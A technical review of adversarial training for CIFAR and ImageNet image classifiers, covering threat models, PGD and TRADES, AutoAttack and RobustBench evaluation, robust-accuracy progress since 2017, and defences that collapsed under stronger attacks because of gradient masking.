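# Adversarial training on CIFAR and ImageNet: measured progress since 2017 and its projected ceiling

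## How robust accuracy is defined and measured

Adversarial training is a way to make machine-learning models, most often image classifiers, harder to fool. An image classifier takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "horse" or "truck". Today's classifiers are neural networks, and someone who knows the network can make it return a wrong label by altering a picture so slightly that a person would hardly notice. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example. Adversarial training generates adversarial examples while the network is still learning and trains it to label them correctly.

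Adversarial training took its present form in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017). On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs that is the field's main test, a network trained with their version classifies about 44% of attacked pictures correctly. The best network in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) classifies about 74% correctly. The best classifiers get almost all unaltered pictures right. Seven years of work therefore covered a little more than half the distance from 44% to 100%. Judging where those thirty points came from, and whether the rest is within reach, requires knowing what the percentages measure.

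### The attacker and the budget

A robustness score depends on a threat model, which specifies what the attacker knows and may change. The standard benchmarks assume a white-box attacker, who has the full network and can compute how its output responds to any change in the image, which makes defense hard. When Mądry and colleagues attacked their CIFAR-10 network directly, with seven attack steps, it classified 50.0% of the test images correctly. When they created the altered images using a separately trained copy and then tested the original network on them, it classified 64.2% correctly.

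As for what the attacker may change, a computer stores a colour picture as a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, each between 0 and 255. The L-infinity budget, written ε, caps the change to every one of these values separately. Under a budget of 8/255, the usual one on CIFAR, a value of 120 may become anything from 112 to 128. Under 4/255, the usual one on ImageNet, it may become anything from 116 to 124. That is about 3% and 1.6% of the full range. There is no cap on how many values change, so an attacker is free to change all of them. (Some older work uses 0.031 in place of 8/255, which comes to 7.9 levels and makes the test very slightly easier.)

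The score is meaningful only if the budget is small. Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker who may move each value by more than half the range can turn any picture into a uniform grey square, which no classifier can label. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2021), the paper behind the field's public leaderboard, relies on budgets that earlier researchers chose so that no permitted change should alter the true label. This is an assumption about how pictures look to people, and the definition of the budget does not guarantee it.

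Most of the evidence comes from three datasets. CIFAR-10 has ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. CIFAR-100 has the same number of training pictures, at the same size, but divides them among 100 classes. ImageNet has larger pictures, more of them for training, and more classes.

| Dataset | Picture size in pixels | Classes | Training pictures | Per class | Usual budget |
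|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 32 × 32 | 10 | 50,000 | 5,000 | 8/255 |
| CIFAR-100 | 32 × 32 | 100 | 50,000 | 500 | 8/255 |
| ImageNet | varies; commonly cropped to 224 × 224 | 1,000 | about 1.28 million | about 1,300 at most | 4/255 |

Because the ImageNet budget is half the CIFAR one, a score of 60% on each would not describe equally robust networks.

### Training as a contest

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the network's average loss small, where the loss is a number that grows as the network gives less probability to the correct label. Mądry and colleagues put an attacker inside that average:

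$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big(\max_{\delta\in S} L(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y)\Big)$$

The picture x and its correct label y are drawn from the data distribution D, and f is the network with weights θ. The perturbation δ is the change the attacker adds to the picture, and S is the set of all perturbations within the budget. L is the loss, and 𝔼 averages it over pictures. The inner part of the formula is the attacker's problem, which is to find the perturbation in S that raises the loss most. The outer part is the trainer's problem, which is to choose weights that keep the average loss low even under those perturbations.

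Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network. A CIFAR picture holds 3,072 values, and at 8/255 each can take up to 17 whole-number settings, which makes something like 10 to the power of 3,780 pictures. The usual approximation is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from a random perturbation within the budget and repeats one update:

$$\delta^{t}=\mathrm{proj}_{S}\Big(\delta^{t-1}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{\delta}L(f_\theta(x+\delta^{t-1}),y)\big)\Big)$$

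For example, a red value might be 120 in the original picture, with a budget of 8 levels, a step size α of 2 levels and a perturbation so far of +7, which makes the value 127. The attacker runs the picture through the network and then works backwards to get the gradient, which measures how the loss would change if this value rose slightly. If the gradient is positive, the attacker adds 2 to the perturbation. The result, +9, is over the budget, so the projection ("proj" in the formula) reduces it to +8, and the value becomes 128. If the gradient is negative, the attacker subtracts 2 and reaches +5, which needs no correction. The attacker updates all 3,072 values this way at once, each according to the sign of its own gradient. The update ignores the gradient's size because the budget caps each value separately, so to a first approximation the loss rises most when every value takes a full step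 in its own harmful direction. The attacker also keeps each value between 0 and 255.

Mądry and colleagues used seven PGD steps per training picture on CIFAR-10, and Bartoldson and colleagues use ten. Training with a single large step takes less computation, but it fails at this perturbation budget. The 2017 networks trained that way learned to handle the narrow range of pictures that a one-step attack produces, but had no resistance to PGD.

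The evidence that PGD comes close to the worst case is experimental. For several test images, Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack from 100,000 random points within the budget. The runs ended at many different perturbations, but with very similar losses and no extreme outliers. They conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients will not do much better, but noted that isolated, far worse perturbations could exist where no run landed.

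Many of the stronger results use a different loss, TRADES, from Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. They start from an identity. A network fails on an attacked picture either because it was wrong about the original, or because it was right but the picture lies so close to a decision boundary that the budget reaches across. Robust error is the sum of the two shares, and TRADES gives each its own term:

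$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big(L(f_\theta(x),y)+\beta\max_{\delta\in S}L\big(f_\theta(x),\,f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\Big)$$

The left-hand term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered image. The other term penalizes predictions that change under attack, and it does not use the correct label. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020), the penalty is a KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The weight β (which Zhang and colleagues write as 1/λ) sets the balance between the two terms. When they raised β from 0.1 to 5 in a test on a small network, accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack rose from 26.5% to 50.6%, while accuracy on unaltered images fell from 91.3% to 81.7%.

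They also give a toy case in which the conflict is total. The data lie on a line divided into stripes of width ε that alternate between two classes. A classifier that labels every stripe correctly makes no errors on unaltered points, but an attacker can push every point into a neighbouring stripe, where it is misclassified. A classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong half the time, and no attacker can make it worse. The conflict is far less severe for real photographs, so the example proves that a trade-off can exist but gives little indication of its size on CIFAR.

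### Counting failures

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a network labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it labels correctly under every perturbation within the budget. An image that the network mislabels without any perturbation counts as a failure, so robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy.

Computing the exact share of pictures that a network classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation is intractable for networks of useful size, so researchers run attacks and count the pictures still classified correctly. A successful attack proves that the network isn't robust on that picture, but when an attack fails, a better one might still succeed. The measured figure is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy, and how tight it is depends on the attack. Certified accuracy is a lower bound because it counts only pictures for which a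 mathematical proof rules out any successful perturbation. Croce and colleagues note that these lower bounds often fall far short of true robust accuracy and leave them out of their measurements.

A weak or badly tuned attack makes a network look more robust than it is, and for years each team tuned its own. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, proposed AutoAttack, a fixed package of four attacks with nothing for the evaluator to tune.

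Two of the attacks in AutoAttack are versions of Auto-PGD, which sets its own step size. Auto-PGD starts with steps of twice the perturbation budget and checks its progress at set points. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stalled, it halves the step size and resumes from the best perturbation so far. One version, APGD-CE, maximises the usual cross-entropy loss. It can fail when a network is extremely confident, because the gradient of that loss is then so small that the computer rounds it to zero, leaving the attack no direction to follow. The other version, targeted APGD-DLR, therefore maximises a loss built from ratios of the network's output scores, which stays the same when all the scores are multiplied by a constant. It tries nine wrong labels in turn. One defence in Croce and Hein's tests kept 89% accuracy against APGD-CE but 0%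 against APGD-DLR.

The other two attacks are targeted FAB and Square Attack. Targeted FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, again trying nine wrong labels, and succeeds if that perturbation fits the budget. Square Attack uses no gradients, so it is included for networks whose gradients are misleading. It makes random changes to the picture, checks the network's output scores and keeps the changes that help, using up to 5,000 queries per picture.

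A picture counts as a failure if any of the four attacks succeeds. On the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, the attacks individually left 44.75% (APGD-CE), 44.28% (APGD-DLR), 44.75% (FAB) and 53.10% (Square Attack) of the test pictures correctly classified. The network classified 44.04% correctly under all four. Of the 10,000 test pictures, 24 withstood APGD-DLR, the strongest single attack, but were misclassified under at least one of the others.

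In practice the attacks run one after another, each only on the images the network still classifies correctly. The documentation for Croce and colleagues' software gives a small example with 50 CIFAR-10 images and a network from 2019. The network classifies 46 of the 50 correctly before any attack. A plain PGD attack leaves 29 correct, or 58%. APGD-CE, applied afresh to the same 46, fools the network on 19 and leaves 27. APGD-DLR then fools it on one more, leaving 26 of the 50 correct, or 52%. The stronger attacks lower the same network's measured robust accuracy by six percentage points.

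Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack. An adaptive attack, which an expert designs against one particular defence, is a stronger test. Adaptive attacks are slow to build, and two experts may build different ones, so they are a poor basis for ranking defences.

### The leaderboard's rules

RobustBench tries to get the benefit of both. Its maintainers run AutoAttack on each submitted network themselves, and they invite anyone with a better attack to send in the result. A submission needs a public paper and the trained weights. The maintainers may temporarily list a network without its weights if its makers have run AutoAttack on it, but they mark the result as unverified.

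RobustBench also excludes some kinds of network because standard attacks give unreliable results on them. An entry's gradients must not be zero almost everywhere, which rules out networks that round their input coarsely. It must return the same output each time it is given the same image, which rules out defences that add random noise. It also must not solve an optimisation problem while classifying, because computing gradients through that process is very hard or takes a great deal of computation. Croce and colleagues argue that defences of these kinds mostly obstruct the attack without making the network more robust, but they concede that the exclusions may bias the leaderboard. The exclusions seem worthwhile because they make results comparable, but they limit RobustBench records to deterministic, differentiable classifiers.

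Each entry lists its accuracy under AutoAttack and its best known robust accuracy, which is the lowest figure found by any accepted evaluation, whether AutoAttack or a stronger one. For most entries the two figures are equal or differ by a few hundredths of a point, but the gap can be larger. In the April 2026 copy of RobustBench's CIFAR-100 list, a network with an added filtering step called MeanSparse has 44.78% accuracy under AutoAttack and a best known robust accuracy of 42.25%. The lower figure comes from Auto-PGD with a workaround that supplies a usable gradient for an operation that has none. The list ranks by best known robust accuracy, so this network is second rather than first. Both figures are upper bounds on true robust accuracy, so when they differ, the lower one is the better estimate.

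The software also raises a warning when Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient-based attacks. An attack with less information should not succeed where those attacks failed, so when it does, the gradients are probably misleading. The rule came from a network whose robust accuracy was 18.5% under AutoAttack and dropped to 7.4% when the maintainers restarted Square Attack 30 times.

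### What one training step costs

All of this makes adversarial training computationally demanding. Bartoldson and colleagues measure the computation in forward passes, each of which runs a picture through the network to produce a set of output scores. An ordinary training iteration needs one forward pass and one backward pass, which computes the gradients for the weights. The backward pass takes about as much computation as two forward passes, so the iteration takes about three units in total.

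In an adversarial iteration with ten PGD steps and the TRADES loss, each PGD step takes one forward pass and one backward pass. A forward pass takes 1 unit of compute. The backward pass also takes only about 1 unit, because it computes gradients for the image and not for the weights, so ten steps take 20 units. One more forward pass computes the predictions on the clean image, which the attack tries to move away from. The TRADES loss then takes two forward passes, one on the clean image and one on the attacked image, and the final backward pass through both takes 4 units. The total is 20 + 1 + 2 + 4 = 27 units, nine times the compute of an ordinary iteration. Reusing the clean predictions could save one unit. Most of the compute goes to the attack, so using fewer steps reduces the total. The seven-step recipe of 2017, which has no TRADES term, takes 14 + 3 = 17 units.

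## The CIFAR-10 leaderboard from 2017 to 2026

Eight networks account for nearly all of the rise from 44% to 74% on CIFAR-10. The TRADES network overtook Mądry and colleagues' 2017 network in January 2019. Four months later, *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Carmon et al., 2019) improved on TRADES by training on extra pictures from outside CIFAR-10. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (Gowal et al., 2020) and *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (Rebuffi et al., 2021) also used outside pictures, with much larger networks. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang et al., 2023) switched to synthetic pictures made by a generative model. *Robust Principles* (Peng et al., 2023) changed the design of the network, and Bartoldson and colleagues set the current record in 2024.

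The scores below are the best known robust accuracies listed on RobustBench on 2 April 2026. Each date is when the paper first appeared, often months before a conference published it. Most of the networks are WideResNets, the usual convolutional networks in this field. WRN-70-16 means a WideResNet of depth 70 whose layers are 16 times the basic width. The last column is clean accuracy minus robust accuracy, the share of images that a network labels correctly without an attack but incorrectly under one.

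| First published | Work | Network | Added training pictures | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Correct until attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2017 | Mądry and colleagues | WRN-34-10 | none | 87.14% | 44.04% | 43.10% |
| January 2019 | TRADES | WRN-34-10 | none | 84.92% | 53.08% | 31.84% |
| May 2019 | Carmon and colleagues | WRN-28-10 | real | 89.69% | 59.53% | 30.16% |
| October 2020 | Gowal and colleagues (2020) | WRN-70-16 | real | 91.10% | 65.87% | 25.23% |
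| March 2021 | Rebuffi and colleagues | WRN-70-16 | real | 92.23% | 66.56% | 25.67% |
| February 2023 | Wang and colleagues | WRN-70-16 | 50 million synthetic | 93.25% | 70.69% | 22.56% |
| August 2023 | Peng and colleagues | modified WRN-70-16 | 50 million synthetic | 93.27% | 71.07% | 22.20% |
| April 2024 | Bartoldson and colleagues | WRN-94-16 | 300 million synthetic | 93.68% | 73.71% | 19.97% |

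The early rows show retrospective scores, since AutoAttack dates from 2020. The first network, from 2017, scores 44.04% on AutoAttack but scored 50.0% on the attack used at the time. The results reported as they came out therefore started higher and climbed more slowly than the ones here. The TRADES row also uses a slightly smaller budget of 0.031.

The table leaves out two short-lived records. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) reached 54.92% in the same month as TRADES, and *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* reached 60.04% in April 2020. Including them would make the early steps smaller but would not change the overall curve.

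### How fast the record rose

October 2020 divides the climb into two periods of almost equal length, and progress was much slower in the second. The size of the slowdown depends on the measure of progress.

| Period | Months | Points gained | Points per year | Fall in robust error | Fall in robust error per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2017 to October 2020 | 40 | 21.83 | 6.5 | 39% | 14% |
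| October 2020 to April 2024 | 42 | 7.84 | 2.2 | 23% | 7% |
| April 2024 to April 2026 | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

In points per year, the pace fell by about two thirds. The slowdown is smaller when measured by robust error, the share of test pictures on which the network fails. Robust error fell from 55.96% to 34.13% in the first stretch and to 26.29% in the second, so the yearly proportional reduction fell by about half. The two measures differ because each point is a larger share of the error when less error remains. Raising robust accuracy from 44% to 45% removes one failure in 56, while raising it from 73% to 74% removes one in 27.

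The choice of axis matters even more when extrapolating the trend. At 2.2 points a year, the record would go from 73.71% to 100% by about the start of 2036. If robust error instead kept falling by 7% a year, the record would be about 89% on that date and would never reach 100%. Both calculations use the same two networks as endpoints, so the difference comes from the choice of axis. Both are poor forecasts, and neither accounts for the resources needed to gain the extra points.

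The record also moves in jumps. It stayed at 66.56% for 23 months, from March 2021 to February 2023, until Wang and colleagues raised it by 4.13 points. The present pause is about as long, so its length alone is weak evidence that adversarial training has reached a limit. Some of the smaller gains may not be real progress. Peng and colleagues beat Wang and colleagues by 0.38 points, or 38 of the 10,000 test images, while the sampling error on a single score of around 70% is about 46 images. Comparing the two models on the same images is more precise than that, but a lead this small could still come from chance variation in training.

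TRADES divides a network's errors under attack into pictures it gets wrong even without an attack and pictures it gets wrong only when attacked. These made up 12.86% and 43.10% of all pictures for the 2017 network, and 6.32% and 19.97% for the 2024 record. About 23 of the nearly 30 points gained therefore came from better resistance to attack, and the other 6.5 from recognising more pictures without an attack.

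About a quarter of the record network's failures are now mistakes on unaltered pictures. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which compares the clean accuracy of robust and ordinary networks, reports that the best ordinary classifier gets only 0.5% of CIFAR-10 pictures wrong. Matching that error rate would improve the record network's robust accuracy, but by less than its clean accuracy, because an attacker might still fool it on the pictures it had newly learned to recognise.

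### Comparing networks that differ in one respect

The record networks differ in several ways at once, so the series can't show what caused the rise. The rest of the leaderboard is more useful because some pairs of entries differ mainly in one way. For example, several teams trained the same architecture, WRN-70-16, on different data.

Gowal and colleagues (2020) trained a WRN-70-16 on only the CIFAR-10 training images and reached a robust accuracy of 57.14%. When they added real images from other sources, it reached 65.87%. Wang and colleagues trained the same architecture with 50 million synthetic images and reached 70.69%. That is 13.55 points above the first result, nearly half of the total rise since 2017.

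The extra real images seem to have helped mostly by making the network a better classifier in general, and only secondarily by making it more resistant to attack. They raised clean accuracy by 5.81 points, from 85.29% to 91.10%, and robust accuracy by 8.73 points. The share of images that the network classified correctly only when they were not attacked therefore fell by just 2.92 points.

Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues, in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021), trained a WRN-70-16 with 100 million synthetic pictures, twice as many as Wang and colleagues used two years later. Its robust accuracy is 66.10%, 4.59 points below that of Wang and colleagues' network. The two runs had the same length and batch size, according to a table in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025). The number of pictures can't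 explain the later network's higher accuracy, since it trained on fewer, but their quality might, because Wang and colleagues used a newer generator. Clean accuracy rose by 4.51 points, from 88.74% to 93.25%, which accounts for almost all of the gain in robust accuracy. The share of pictures classified correctly until attacked hardly changed, from 22.64% to 22.56%.

Other entries use roughly the same data but differ in network size. PreActResNet-18 in the table below is a small convolutional network. WRN-28-10 has 36 million weights and WRN-70-16 has 267 million.

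| Added training pictures | PreActResNet-18 | WRN-28-10 | WRN-70-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million synthetic (Rebuffi and colleagues) | 56.66% | 60.73% | 64.20% |
| 100 million synthetic (Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues) | 58.50% | 63.38% | 66.10% |
| real (Gowal and colleagues, 2020) | no entry | 62.76% | 65.87% |

With the same 100 million synthetic images, the largest network's robust accuracy is 7.60 points higher than the smallest's. The last 2.72 points come from moving from WRN-28-10 to WRN-70-16, which has more than seven times as many weights. Clean accuracy rises only from 87.35% to 88.74% between the smallest network and the largest, so a larger network in these entries mostly improves resistance to attack.

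Increasing model size appears to help less when training data are limited. *LAS-AT* (2022) reports that, with no added images, its WRN-70-16 beats its WRN-34-10 by just 1.35 points. Gowal and colleagues (2020), also without added images, gained 0.32 points by moving from WRN-34-20 to WRN-70-16. If that pattern is real, it makes little sense to divide the thirty points between model size and data, because the effect of each depends on the other.

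These comparisons suggest causes but don't prove them. A leaderboard entry is one trained network, usually the best its team could produce, and teams tune many settings that the leaderboard doesn't record. The rows of the table above also differ in more than the number of images. According to the table in Wu and colleagues, the WRN-70-16 with 1 million synthetic images was trained for 800 epochs (an epoch is usually one pass through the training set), while the one with 100 million was trained for 2,000. Some of the 1.90-point difference between them could come from longer training.

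*Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022) also reports networks trained with 1 million synthetic images, and its results give a sense of how much the unrecorded settings matter. Its WRN-28-10 scores 61.04%, slightly above the 60.73% of Rebuffi and colleagues, but its WRN-70-16 scores 63.35%, below their 64.20%. Because the better recipe depends on the network, differences of less than a point between papers are hard to attribute to any particular cause. The 8.73-point gain from extra real images is much better evidence because it is far larger and comes from a single team.

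Controlled experiments support this. In *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) trained 320 WideResNets on CIFAR-10, varying the model size, the loss, the number of attack steps and the use of 1 million synthetic images. They then fitted a model to predict robust accuracy from these settings, and found that the most useful predictors were synthetic data, the choice of loss and the number of weights. Without synthetic images, results depended heavily on the loss and on whether the final network used averaged weights. With synthetic images, those choices mattered less and model size mattered more, consistent with the leaderboard entries. Debenedetti and colleagues present these drivers as a hypothesis, and they found some of the top-performing techniques hard to reproduce exactly.

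### Progress without added pictures

Entries trained only on CIFAR-10's own images give a rough idea of how much progress has come from better methods alone. They are hard to pick out because RobustBench does not count synthetic images as extra data. For example, its extra-data column lists the 2024 record as using none, and only a note beside the entry mentions the 300 million synthetic images it used.

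Among networks without such notes, the best result rose from 44.04% in 2017 to 53.08% with TRADES and 57.14% in October 2020, then barely moved. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, which first appeared under another title in June 2021, reached 58.04% with a WRN-34-10. *Data filtering for efficient adversarial training* (2024) reached 58.09% with a WRN-34-20, a gain of five images out of 10,000. From October 2020 to April 2024, the overall record rose by nearly eight points.

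The leaderboard understates what is possible without extra images because it lists only submitted networks. Rebuffi and colleagues reported 60.07% with no external data in *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (2021), but that network isn't listed. Counting that result, progress after October 2020 was about three points instead of one, and it still came early.

In a more recent result that is not on the leaderboard, Wu and colleagues used a vision transformer, a network that cuts a picture into patches and learns which patches to relate to one another. Trained on CIFAR-10 alone, it was 56.85% accurate under a 40-step PGD attack, and would probably score lower under AutoAttack. A similar transformer trained with synthetic data scored 73.52% under the PGD attack, and a version trained for twice as long scored 71.31% under AutoAttack. This newer type of network still needs extra data, and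 may need more than older types. Without synthetic data, the transformer's clean accuracy was only 77.16%, ten points below that of the 2017 network.

The same experiment is also one of the cleanest tests of added data, because Wu and colleagues changed only the mixture of real and synthetic images between runs. Robust accuracy under the PGD attack rose from 56.85% to 73.77% when nine tenths of the images were synthetic, and was 73.56% with synthetic images alone. The added data probably caused the gain of nearly 17 points, though a WideResNet would probably gain less, since transformers are prone to overfit small datasets.

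Methods that use no extra training images have gained 14 to 16 points since 2017, depending on whether one accepts the 60.07% result. The remaining 14 to 16 points are a rough estimate of what extra images have contributed to the record. Those gains have appeared only in networks trained with extra images, but these networks were usually also larger and trained for longer.

### Where the record stands

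The network from Bartoldson and colleagues still leads the April 2026 list in best known robust accuracy, at 73.71%, about 2.6 points above the previous record. A network with the MeanSparse filtering step has a higher AutoAttack score, 75.28%, but a stronger attack cut its accuracy to 73.10%. Bunzel's *VanillaBench* (July 2026) nonetheless calls that network the most robust because it ranks networks by AutoAttack score. Bunzel counts 98 robust CIFAR-10 networks on the leaderboard, the same number as in April, and none dates from after 2024.

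Two years without a new record could mean that nobody has done better or that people have stopped submitting their networks, and the leaderboard alone can't show which. When Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software, checked RobustBench's code at the end of August 2025, the last change was five months old. The leaderboard also has no newer networks of any rank, so it more likely stopped tracking the field than included new work that fell short of the record. The zeros in the table of rates may therefore be weak evidence about research since 2024.

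At least one later paper claims higher robust accuracy than the record network. Wu and colleagues report 74.97% under AutoAttack (74.94% in their detailed results table) for a vision transformer with 302 million weights, trained for 10,000 epochs with the 50 million synthetic images of Wang and colleagues. A 2,000-epoch run reached 72.17%, so more than half of the transformer's final lead over the WRN-70-16 of Wang and colleagues came with the longer training. The transformer's claimed clean accuracy is 95.76%, about two points above the record network's. That would account for its higher robust accuracy, since it resists attacks slightly less well. It classifies 20.79% of all test images correctly until they are attacked, compared with 19.97% for the record network.

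The transformer's claimed score is not in the April 2026 list, and published scores sometimes fall sharply under independent testing. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) cut one defence's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 62% to 11%. That defence combined random noise with an unusual way of merging predictions, which together gave attackers misleading gradients. The transformer uses standard parts and TRADES training, so a drop that large is unlikely, though a small one is more plausible. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (2024) compared one strong attack with an ensemble of 17 and found differences of less than one point for the top-ranked CIFAR-10 networks. The transformer's claimed lead is 1.26 points, so it might well survive such a test, but 73.71%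 remains the highest independently evaluated figure.

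## Which reported gains survived stronger attacks

A network's measured robust accuracy can only fall as attacks improve, so a claimed gain is unreliable until someone has tried hard to break the network. Several teams have done this since 2020. Networks trained on strong attacks lost little of their measured robustness. Most methods that had seemed to beat them by other means lost their advantage, usually because they had disabled the original attack without making the network robust.

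### Gradient masking

PGD and three of AutoAttack's four attacks follow gradients. Zhang and colleagues use the term "gradient masking" for cases where the local gradient does not usefully point towards the nearest adversarial example. The adversarial examples still exist, but the attack can't find them, so the model scores high on the test.

The simplest cause is the extreme confidence that can defeat APGD-CE. If z_i is the network's output score for class i, p_i is the probability it gives that class and y is the correct class, the gradient of the usual loss is:

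$$\nabla_x L=(p_y-1)\,\nabla_x z_y+\sum_{i\neq y}p_i\,\nabla_x z_i$$

When p_y is almost 1, every other p_i is almost 0, so all the terms of the gradient are close to 0. If the correct class's score is 5 higher than each of nine others, each wrong class has a probability of about 0.6%, and the gradient is usable. Multiplying all the scores by 100 changes no decision, but it increases the lead to 500 and reduces each wrong class's probability to about 10 to the power of −217, which standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. PGD then fails because it has no gradient to follow, even though the network is as easy to fool as before.

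Croce and Hein tested *Controlling Neural Level Sets*, a defence from 2019. Auto-PGD with the usual loss left 79.67% of the images correctly classified, barely below the clean accuracy of 81.30%. With a loss that does not depend on the scale of the classifier's scores, it left 41.16%. Dividing the scores by a constant was enough to make ordinary PGD far more effective. *Controlling Neural Level Sets* had reported 43.17%, so its evaluation had evidently not relied on the failing attack.

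Other defences mask gradients on purpose. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) explains that k-Winners-Take-All (2020) keeps only the largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the picture changes which values are largest, so the output jumps and the gradient at one point is a poor guide to the output nearby. The defence's reported robust accuracy was 52.4%. In Croce and Hein's test, the gradient-based FAB attack failed on every picture the network had classified correctly, but the gradient-free Square Attack cut accuracy to 20.44%.

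This defence remained weak even when combined with adversarial training. On RobustBench, an adversarially trained ResNet-18 with the same mechanism has 0.16% accuracy under an adaptive attack, while adversarially trained ResNet-18s without it score above 50%. Masked gradients probably also weakened the attack used in training, so the network was never trained on strong adversarial examples.

Tramèr and colleagues describe two standard ways for an attacker to recover a useful gradient. Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) is for operations that have no usable gradient. The attacker runs the image forwards through the real network, but replaces the operation with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient backwards. Expectation over Transformation (EOT) is for networks with random elements. The attacker computes the gradient many times with fresh randomness and uses the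 average.

A quick check can reveal gradient masking before anyone builds a stronger attack. With a budget of 255/255, an attacker can replace the image entirely, so robust accuracy should be 0%. In *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), which tests attacks on classifiers for voting ballots, one iterative attack still left a ResNet-20 with 16% robust accuracy at that budget. The attack had failed, so its results at smaller budgets were not reliable measures of robustness either.

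### The re-evaluations of 2020

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic networks from recent papers and measured lower robust accuracy than those papers reported for all but one. Thirteen networks lost more than ten percentage points, and eight of those lost more than thirty. They also rechecked nine results for networks with random elements, using an attack that averaged 20 gradients at each step, and accuracy fell by more than ten points in seven of them.

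On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of 8/255 or 0.031, stronger attacks changed the robust accuracy of 18 of the 28 deterministic networks by less than six points. The other ten lost between 11 and 40 points, which changed the ranking.

| CIFAR-10 network | Reported robust accuracy | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Interpolation Training | 68.7% | 36.45% |
| Bilateral Adversarial Training | 66.9% | 26.93% |
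| Carmon and colleagues | 62.5% | 59.53% |
| Feature Scattering | 60.6% | 36.64% |
| TRADES | 56.43% | 53.08% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 47.04% | 44.04% |

Adversarial Interpolation Training's reported score was six points higher than that of Carmon and colleagues, but under AutoAttack it scores below the 2017 network. All three methods that collapsed are forms of adversarial training, so training on altered pictures does not guarantee robustness. The Adversarial Interpolation Training network classified 71.40% of the pictures correctly under Auto-PGD with the usual loss but only 37.54% with the scale-free loss, which points to masked gradients. According to Tramèr and colleagues, a network won't resist strong attacks if the attack used in its training did not reliably find adversarial examples, which is a likely reason for failures of this kind.

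Tramèr and colleagues designed adaptive attacks for thirteen defences from three leading conferences, and all thirteen lost much of their claimed accuracy. Most ended up no more robust than a baseline network without the defence. Almost all of the defences' creators had already tried adaptive attacks themselves. Almost no defence papers did this in 2017, but a third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020. But many creators had reused an attack built for an earlier defence. Others maximised a loss that was a poor proxy for a successful attack, so even a perfect optimiser might have produced an image the network still classified correctly.

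The successful attacks were simpler than the ones in the original papers and needed no new techniques. Twelve of the thirteen teams that built the defences accepted the results, and the other did not reply. Tramèr and colleagues chose the defences to illustrate different ideas, so breaking all thirteen doesn't show how often published defences fail. It does show that surviving an adaptive attack run by its own developers is weak evidence that a defence is robust.

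### Additions to adversarially trained networks

Some later papers claim gains from adding a component to an already robust network. MeanSparse (2024) does this without further training. It measures each feature's average value and spread over a set of pictures. When the network classifies a new picture, MeanSparse replaces any value close to the average with the average and leaves the others unchanged. For example, if a feature averages 0.40 and the threshold is 0.10, a value of 0.47 becomes 0.40, while 0.55 stays as it is. The idea is that small variations around the average contribute little to recognising the picture, but an attacker can exploit them.

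The operation also flattens the gradient. Slightly changing a value within the threshold doesn't affect the output, so the attack gets no gradient from that feature. An attacker can use BPDA to supply a usable gradient in the backward pass while still testing each image on the real network. The leaderboard gives scores for three networks with MeanSparse and a fourth with a neural-ODE block instead. The block transforms features by following a differential equation, designed here to settle at a stable point.

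| Original network | Addition | Original, best known | With addition, AutoAttack | With addition, best known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bartoldson and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | MeanSparse | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| Peng and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | MeanSparse | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| Wang and colleagues, CIFAR-100 | MeanSparse | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| Rebuffi and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | neural-ODE block | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

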